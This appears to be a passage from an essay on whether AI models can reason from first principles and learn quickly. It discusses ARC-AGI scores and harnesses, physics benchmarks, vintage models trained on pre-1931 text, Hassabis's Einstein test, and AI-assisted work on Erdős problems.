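Finding new premises seems to be the same as creating explanatory knowledge. Deutsch would call Einstein's jump a conjecture, and anyone who judges machines by whether they can make one is using the second criterion. Deriving conclusions from premises is different, since a pupil who proves Pythagoras's theorem from the axioms reasons from first principles but adds nothing to mathematics. New knowledge can also come without derivation, as when Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin. Derivation is therefore one of several ways to reach new knowledge, and people can value it separately because it may work where there is no precedent to copy.

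Reasoning from first principles is a criterion about how a system reaches its answer, which is harder to observe than whether the answer is right. One way to test for it is to change a premise. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, planets would no longer follow stable ellipses. A system that reasons from the stated law should reach that conclusion, while one that repeats textbook answers will probably still describe ellipses.

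Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, ran a more abstract version of this test on fourteen language models. Each puzzle gave part of a small mathematical structure and asked for the rest. The simplest one involves a set and an operation that undoes itself when applied twice and must leave one element where it is. The natural answer is a set with a single element. The researchers then required the operation to move something and limited the set to at most three elements. The only solution is then a set of three, in which one element stays in place and the other two swap.

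Without the extra requirements, three leading models (GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 attempts. With them, the same models found the correct alternative in 159 of 162. All fourteen models together gave the excluded answer only once in 13,300 attempts, although two older models that answered without reasoning at length first were almost always wrong in some other way. The best models can evidently give up a habitual answer when the premises rule it out. But Shi and colleagues supplied both the requirements and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself what a theory of gravity should satisfy.

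## Experiments on how fast models learn

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a large model, but experimenters can give the model an unfamiliar task and measure how much practice it needs. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which Chollet began in 2019 and ARC Prize now runs. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the top scores on the second and third versions rose from near zero to almost perfect. How much of this rise reflects faster learning depends on what the systems had practised beforehand and what they could remember during the test.

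### Puzzles with a few examples

In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. Solvers get two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. In one version 1 puzzle that Vahdati and colleagues describe, the first grid contains red line segments, and the second adds a light-blue diamond around each segment, symmetrical about the line. The solver sees two such pairs and must draw the diamonds for a new set of lines.

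Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps. In one puzzle, part of the grid is a key showing coloured shapes with different numbers of holes. The solver has to recognise the key, work out that size and outline don't matter, and colour the other shapes by their number of holes. People take about 30 seconds on a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds on a version 2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

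ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all of these puzzles is true of groups but not of the average person. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the private version 1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved all of them. But Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average online worker solved 77 percent of a public set. For version 2, each puzzle was solved by at least two people, while the average tester solved 60 percent.

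OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on version 2 in May 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent by February 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent that November. Progress was as fast in ARC Prize's open contest, where entries run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent a year later.

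Larger training sets alone did not produce this rise. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the latest models still did poorly even on version 1 if they had to answer without first reasoning at length. This suggests that the successful models work out much of the answer during the test, although training may have taught them how.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another pours or dips paint, and the player must reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in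 the earlier ones.

The score depends on action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took, when both are seeing the game for the first time. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the system's count,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. A system that takes 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25 percent for the level instead of 50. One that takes 100 would get 1 percent, though in practice ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the human count. Beating the human baseline earns a small bonus on a level, but no game can score above 100 percent.

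Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level. A system finishes the first level in 10 actions and the next two in 20 each, and then gets stuck. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.15

or 15 percent. A system that finished all five levels in 20 actions each would score only 25 percent. A low score can therefore mean that a system seldom wins, or that it wins wastefully.

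To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game, and considered the game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so a score of 100 percent means matching a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The testers earned a bonus for each game they solved but nothing for using few actions, so they could perhaps have used fewer.

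### From under 1 percent to 100

ARC Prize bases its official scores on 55 "semi-private" games, which it does not publish but must send to the companies' servers to test their models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
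| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, while Faisal gives 81.2 percent. By either figure, Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard setup.

The early failures were mostly failures to learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of two models that scored below half a percent. The models often noticed what a key did but could not turn this into a plan. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, so its prior knowledge hurt its performance. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first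 level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be finished despite this mistake, but the second required the real rule, and the model never recovered.

GPT-6 Astra did much better at this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models understand a game, they usually play it in about as few actions as people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

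### What the setups change

The same model can score 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on the software around it, often called a harness. The harness that OpenAI criticised in July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness removed the oldest of these once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The current standard setup lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes.

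The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it grows too long instead of cutting off the beginning. When OpenAI tested these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text, since it no longer had to work out the game again each turn.

Both setups count actions the same way, but the adapted one seems the better guide to learning speed. The human testers could remember their thinking from a minute earlier, and a model without that ability may lose things it has already learned. Keeping a model's reasoning also adds no information about the games, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies under identical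 conditions. ARC Prize defended it on those grounds when The Decoder covered the dispute, and now publishes both scores.

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The 99 percent score is weak evidence of how fast the models learn, because the games were public and, where the first model scored below 80, the researchers ran a stronger one and kept the better result.

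People who design a harness can also build their own understanding of the games into it. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another game, so the harness had not given it a general ability to learn games.

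### Practice before the test

Action efficiency counts only the practice a system gets during the game, so a high score may partly reflect what the system already knew.

There is good evidence that developers' training data included ARC puzzles. During a test on version 2, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC uses that colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. A developer can go further by having a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to leave the model little to work out during the test. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with versions 1 and 2, intentionally or not.

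Version 3 is harder to prepare for. ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and deliberately gave the private ones different rules. It also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could play two games and still be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of other small games that come without instructions, and the habit of testing each key and writing down the result would carry over. Scores on the standard setup rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in less than two months. Without access to OpenAI's training data, we can't tell how much of that increase came from such practice.

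Small systems are more informative here because we know nearly everything they have learned from. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on ARC's own puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solves 44 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1 and 7 percent of those in version 2. The online workers who averaged 77 percent on version 1 had no such training, but they had a lifetime of experience with shapes. Faisal reports that another small model, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on version 2 in the 2026 contest, well above the previous year's winner.

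A system can also do fairly well with almost no training if its designers supply the right ideas. In Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a program without a neural network searches for short rules that fit the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solves 13.33 percent of version 2's public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. By Chollet's accounting, the detectors are priors, so part of the credit belongs to the people who wrote them.

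### Thinking and money

Action efficiency, like Chollet's formula, does not count thinking time. A model could reason for an hour or use tools between moves without lowering its score.

The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that paid for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain costs well under a cent per game. But computing costs can fall quickly. Vahdati and colleagues report that the cost per puzzle on version 1 fell from $4,500 with o3 to about $12 with GPT-5.2 in one year, and they attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel. On the 55 games, GPT-6 Astra is already more efficient than people if only actions count, but people are still far ahead if efficiency includes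 computing.

### Do games stand for learning in general?

Games suit experiments because the tester can control what the player sees and count every move, but they leave out much of what makes learning difficult elsewhere. ARC's games always respond the same way to the same action, each has a definite goal, and nothing happens while the player is thinking. ARC Prize includes the fixed rules and goals among its reasons for not calling GPT-6 Astra an AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, but thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

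A low score can also mislead. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game before it scored 7.8 percent on version 3. A model could lack whatever the games measured on the standard setup and still be very capable at other tasks.

### A childhood of words

Language models get far more practice with language than people do. In *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (2017), Gilkerson and colleagues recorded American families with young children and counted roughly 12,000 adult words a day within the children's hearing. At that rate, a child has heard about 44 million words by the age of ten, and already speaks fluently. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). That might be 25 trillion words, more than half a million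 times as many as the child has heard.

Children take in visual data as well as words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model of 2024. This weakens the comparison between children and models less than the byte count suggests, because one moment's view is nearly the same as the last, so most of those bytes add little, and Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the task. Landau and Gleitman also showed in *Language and Experience* (1985) that blind children learn to speak well. Sight must therefore be less important for learning a language than the amount of visual data suggests, though it may matter a great deal for learning how objects move.

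A model that learned language slowly can therefore learn a new game quickly, because it can draw on what it already learned. The adults who set ARC Prize's baseline also had decades of experience, and many had presumably played video games. ARC Prize tries to reduce both advantages by leaving out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", but it cannot remove what models or people already know about exploring an unfamiliar system. A cleaner experiment would restrict the model's training data, as researchers did with talkie, a vintage model, when they tested whether it could learn programming.

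### Learning that outlasts the session

Version 3 tests whether a system can carry what it learns from one level to the next, but not from one game to another. ARC Prize's human testers tried about nine games in a session and could get used to the controls, whereas a model normally starts each game afresh. This gives people a slight advantage and means the test cannot measure whether a model becomes a better player with experience, as a person would.

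The main way around this in 2026 has been to save text. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The files remain available when the model's context fills up and a new one begins. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an openly available model on a single graphics card. Its weights did not change in response to the test games.

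GPT-6 Astra kept something closer to a skill when ARC Prize let it write code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added programs to fight and to predict the guards' patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. A later session could start with those programs if someone saved them, so Forrester's complaint that such learning "dies with the run" is partly about how people use the model. But saved programs help only if the model can find the right one and see that it applies, and programs for one maze may be useless in the next game.

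The alternative is to change the weights. For each version, one of Frieder's entries used weights trained with reinforcement learning on recordings of earlier runs. This learning lasts, but it happens before the test, in training that people organise. The system learns a new game within the session and improves its general play separately, whereas a person who plays games all afternoon does both at once.

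Researchers could measure the difference directly by having a model play a hundred unfamiliar games in a row and letting it keep its files. They would then compare the number of actions it took in each of the last ten games with the number taken by an identical model that played only those ten.

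## Experiments on deriving and rediscovering knowledge

In experiments, the best AI models of late 2026 match experts at well-defined calculations from known theory. It is much harder to test whether a model can find a principle it hasn't been given, because the answer is usually in a capable model's training data, and a model trained without it is usually too weak for its failure to mean much.

### Fifty unpublished problems

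In the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Raju and several colleagues then asked other physicists for similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting set of 50 problems, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature.

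Contributors often made a problem by changing a calculation in one of their own papers. One problem was to find the Page time of a certain type of black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out of it. A published paper does a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, while the problem used four dimensions. A solver would normally find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations are ill-behaved. Raju, a co-author of the paper, needed about a day to do this.

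The agents could write and run programs but got no hints. Each attempted the full set once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

In Raju's preliminary results from September, the leading models scored about 60 percent. GPT-6 Astra later scored nearly 90 percent on the full set, at an average cost of less than $3 per answer. When the researchers showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its response attributed the mistakes to the humans. The experts checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them, which brought the score to 49. The original experts made these corrections themselves, and most of the answers are numbers that nobody could reach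 by guessing, which reduces the concern about changing an answer key to agree with the model.

Kagan-Kans also mentions a Turkish physicist who said that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The thesis had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. But a finished thesis may be in the training data, so the unpublished problems are better evidence. Chandra and colleagues still can't rule out that some answers to those problems leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve them.

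### Recalling and deriving

Most models did about as well without web search as with it. This is surprising because some problems use notation that makes sense only to someone who has read a particular paper. A model cannot work out another author's choice of symbols by reasoning, so one that solves such a problem offline must remember the paper. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

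The changed calculations had new answers, so memory alone can't explain the results. The models apparently recalled a method and used it to derive the new answers. In Musk's terms this is partly reasoning by analogy, because the solver adapts an existing calculation, as most working physicists do.

Some of the mistakes look like recitation. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the published paper and used its formulas for five dimensions unchanged. Even Opus once took its starting data from a reference when the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake offline.

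Critics used to argue that language models did little more than repeat familiar answers. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was very good at adding in base 10 but far worse in base 9, although the method is the same. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but failed completely beyond a certain size, even with the solution method in the prompt. Moving a tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. A widely read reply pointed out that the full list of moves could exceed the models' output limit, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the models could write a short program to solve the tower. The Apple result showed that those models were unreliable at writing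 out every step of a long procedure, but it is weak evidence about whether they understood the procedure, and the models are now well out of date. The 2026 models that Shi and colleagues tested gave up the habitual answer almost every time the premises ruled it out.

Low scores on published physics tests seemed to support the critics for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32 percent on CritPt, a collection of research-level questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six such tests to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault. In the three tests that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 apparent errors and attributed four to the model. In one case, the official answer for the tension in a rope was √6*P*/18, and the grading program gave no credit for the equivalent *P*/(3√6). After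 the physicists repaired or dropped faulty questions and replaced the graders, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 percent on the remaining CritPt questions.

These corrections favour the models. For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so they could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. The corrected scores also leave out questions that nobody could repair. But this bias is probably too small to explain a rise from 32 to 87.5 percent, especially since the physicists reviewed most of CritPt. On the CritPt questions they reviewed, the new grading gave a score of nearly 83 percent before anyone repaired a question.

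### Choosing what to calculate

Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in a physicist's work. Someone first has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems concentrate on details that a physicist would find dull. Agents are also bad at switching from a problem that turns out to be too hard to an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

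*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on 56 tasks that 42 physicists built from their own research. For each task, an agent has to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. An attempt passes only if it satisfies every automatic check and every criterion that the experts consider essential. The best of 26 combinations of model and software passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 percent. People who read the records found that the best agents' main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and that these agents seldom lacked knowledge or failed to carry out a step.

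A pass rate of 27 percent under such a strict rule could still reflect a good deal of useful work. But it is far below the 98 percent on the 50 problems, which supports the view that deriving an answer and doing research are different abilities.

### From orbits to a law

The only problem that every model missed in Chandra and colleagues' set works backwards. It gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. It is little evidence by itself, because the solution depends on a play on the terms in the question. But working back from effects to a law is what Newton did with Kepler's ellipses, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network on this task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

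This is the experiment with simulated solar systems that Zahavy cites. The network, a transformer like those behind most language models but with only 109 million weights, predicted orbits almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had never seen. To find out whether it had also learned about gravity, the researchers trained it a little further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets, and had it predict the rest. Newton's law makes the force a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them:

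*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

A network that already kept track of masses and distances should therefore need only a few examples to learn to predict forces, but this network predicted them poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions in each of five different samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when they ran it on the predictions of a simple comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

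Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Training rewarded the networks only for predicting legal moves. Networks that nearly always did so often represented the board with errors, but still accurately enough to tell which moves were legal.

They also ran a small trial with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet, along with the force at ten of them, and had to supply the missing values. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and most of the answers were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law on request, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

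Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network failed partly because of how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given up to 100 past positions, their network learned Kepler's ellipses, and they could read an orbit's length and width almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. When they limited the network to the two most recent positions, they could read off the gravitational force instead. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they give a planet's position and velocity, which are enough to calculate its motion with Newton's mechanics.

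The version that learned ellipses was the better predictor. This supports the critics' view that training for accurate prediction need not lead to a law, even when the law is simple. The remedy also depended on already knowing the form of Newton's equations, which is why Liu and colleagues chose two positions. They acknowledge that the network never states a law, and that they found the force inside it only because they knew to look for it.

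The same difficulty affects programs designed to discover laws. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that builds symbolic concepts and arrives at Newton's second law and the law of gravitation from simulated experiments, without prior knowledge of physics. But someone chose the experiments and the ways concepts could combine. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) had already warned that the creators of such systems know what they are looking for and may unintentionally build some of the answer into the code.

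### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known test of whether a general system can rediscover a principle. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that managed this would be an AGI. He has also suggested a cutoff of 1901, with special relativity (1905) as the target.

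These versions test different abilities. By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with access to those papers would have the crucial premise and would need to find the mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do. By 1901 Hendrik Lorentz and Joseph Larmor had published much of the mathematics of special relativity. A model would still need to take the constant speed of light as a premise and give up absolute time. The 1901 version is therefore the better test of finding a premise, although special relativity is much simpler than general relativity.

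A careful trial would need more than a cutoff date. Developers would submit their system before learning which discovery it had to make. Independent experts would choose the discovery and assemble training data from everything known before it. The prompt would describe a puzzle that troubled scientists at the time, without drawing attention to clues that look important only in hindsight. The system could ask for the result of any experiment that was feasible then, and a team of assistants would supply it. The experts would accept any theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

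That last rule would exclude some reasonable theories. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a consistent theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's. It gave the wrong drift for Mercury's orbit, but the drift might have had some other cause, and nobody had yet measured how much the sun bends starlight. A system that produced Nordström's theory would fail the test, even though it had proposed a new principle that competent physicists of the day took seriously. Graders would do better to judge the system's reasoning against the evidence of the time than to check whether it reached Einstein's theory.

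### Models that stop in 1900 or 1930

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Relativity has shaped how modern textbooks explain light, mass and time, so a model could draw on it without mentioning Einstein. Researchers therefore train vintage models from scratch on old text.

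Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026) comes closest to the 1901 version of the test. It has 3.3 billion weights and trained on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger vintage model, which has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on about 140 times as much text as talkie and more than 1,600 times as much as Machina Mirabilis.

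The old text is also of poor quality. Every page had to go through a scanner and character-recognition software, which can turn "the people" into "^he people". In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. More advanced AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would give the model knowledge it is meant to rediscover.

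Small size and poor data have a large effect. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, talkie scored between 20 and 23 on knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, an ordinary modern model, scored 98. When the test measured which answers each model assigned the highest probability, talkie came first because it has absorbed the style of the period. But talkie knows much less about its own period than a modern model does, so it is a poor stand-in for a physicist of that time.

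Talkie can't be used for either version of Hassabis's test, because relativity was already well known by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter or the abstract computing machine that Turing described in 1936. In an early experiment of their own, they showed vintage models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. The models solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on the web, although larger models did better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write one that decodes it. The model copied the function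 and changed a plus sign to a minus, a small step that it can't have learned from reading other people's code. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.

In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) tested talkie on a real discovery. In 1937 Claude Shannon, then a master's student, showed that electrical switching circuits follow the same rules as George Boole's algebra of logic, which became a foundation of computer design. Sloan asked talkie whether there might be any correspondence between circuits and Boole's logic. The reply was "I think not," with the explanation that logic is independent of electricity. The question contained most of the idea, so even a yes would have been weak evidence that talkie could rediscover it. The idea was also within reach before 1931, since Peirce had suggested in a private letter of 1886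 that electrical switches could carry out logical operations.

Sloan adds that this was not a fair test, because talkie was not trained to reason at length before answering. He also thinks connections like Shannon's are a more sensible target than relativity, because they are simpler to state, science would benefit from more of them, and finding a match between two bodies of writing seems closer to what language models are good at. Farmer's example, the model that matched gravitational-wave traces with maps of mass, is of this type.

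### How the future leaks in

Leakage affects even models built to avoid it. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list some of his laws, and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training data for anachronisms, but modern text can still get in when a library records the wrong date for a modern book or an old book has a recent introduction. Modern knowledge can also enter during the later stages of training. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to score talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they say inevitably influenced its behaviour.

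Researchers can check for large leaks of later text into a model's training data by measuring how well the model predicts such text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports this in bits per byte, where a higher number means worse prediction. Talkie's figure rises from 1.14 for text from before its cutoff to 1.61 for text from after it, and the figure for Machina Mirabilis rises from 1.46 to 2.04. Both increases are about 40 percent, so neither model can have been trained on much later text. But a single footnote explaining that light comes in packets of energy would hardly change this average, and it could be enough to compromise an Einstein test.

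A strict filter can also remove too much. Levine and colleagues used mainly English texts so that they could check them properly. Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering published in German, so an English-only model with a cutoff of 1911 would lack much of what he had read.

### Recent papers in place of old physics

Another way to avoid leakage is to ask an ordinary model to rediscover something published after its training ended. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) do this in *AInstein*. They first described the project as recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms, to see whether models could derive them from first principles. The main experiment uses more modest discoveries, from 1,214 papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One model turns each paper's abstract into a problem statement that omits the solution. Another proposes a solution and revises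 it until critics accept it.

The models produced workable solutions to more than 70 percent of the problems, but their solutions closely matched the published ones less than 19 percent of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were solving problems rather than remembering solutions. In a separate blind comparison on newer papers, 20 researchers judged whether the AI proposal or the published method solved the problem better. They chose the AI proposal in 73.5 percent of the cases where they had a preference. The models did worst when a solution required an idea from a distant field, as Darwin's did when he drew on Malthus.

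These results call for some caution. Nobody carried out the proposed solutions, and an untested plan can look better than a real method because its problems haven't shown up yet. The model that scored the 1,214 solutions also wrote some of them. A low rate of rediscovery is consistent with original problem-solving, but it would also occur if the judge accepted plausible plans that don't work. And in every case the model received a clearly stated problem, although Shalyt and colleagues consider asking the right question part of the skill that AI still lacks.

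### Weighing success and failure

A vintage model's failure to discover relativity is almost no evidence about larger models. Suppose someone gives even odds that language models can in principle find such a theory. A model with 3 billion weights might still fail 99 times in 100 if they can, and will always fail if they can't. By Bayes' rule, seeing it fail moves the odds from 1:1 to 0.99:1.

Success would be stronger evidence, by an amount that depends on how easily it could be false. Imagine a much larger vintage model that would succeed half the time if it had the ability. If leaks and helpful prompts would make a model without the ability appear to succeed one time in five, a success multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If better controls cut the false successes to one in a hundred, it multiplies them by 50. (I.e., most of the value of the experiment comes from the controls. The probabilities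 here are only for illustration.)

As controls, experimenters can search the training data for the key ideas, test the model on events after its cutoff, and remove clues from the prompt one at a time. If a model states that acceleration and gravity are equivalent only when the prompt describes a physicist in an accelerating box, most of the idea came from the prompt. Experimenters should also publish every attempt, because if a model writes a thousand speculative answers and a person picks the one that resembles Einstein's, the person has judged which idea is worth pursuing.

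Even Machina Mirabilis trained on far more text than Einstein could have read. If vintage models fail because they have too little text, they are certainly slow learners by human standards, but they may still be able to find principles if trained on more.

Even a perfect rediscovery would leave some doubt about whether hindsight helped, because the people who set the test know the answer. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* therefore recommends looking for new understanding instead of rediscovery.

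## Discoveries made with AI in mathematics and physics

A discovery avoids the problem of hindsight if nobody knew the answer when the work began, but someone has to confirm that nobody did. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Seven months later an OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem that had certainly been open.

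### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. The extra part of the exponent, *C*/log log *n*, shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the extra part does so for every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced arrangements in May for which the extra part stays above a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that this number can be 0.014.

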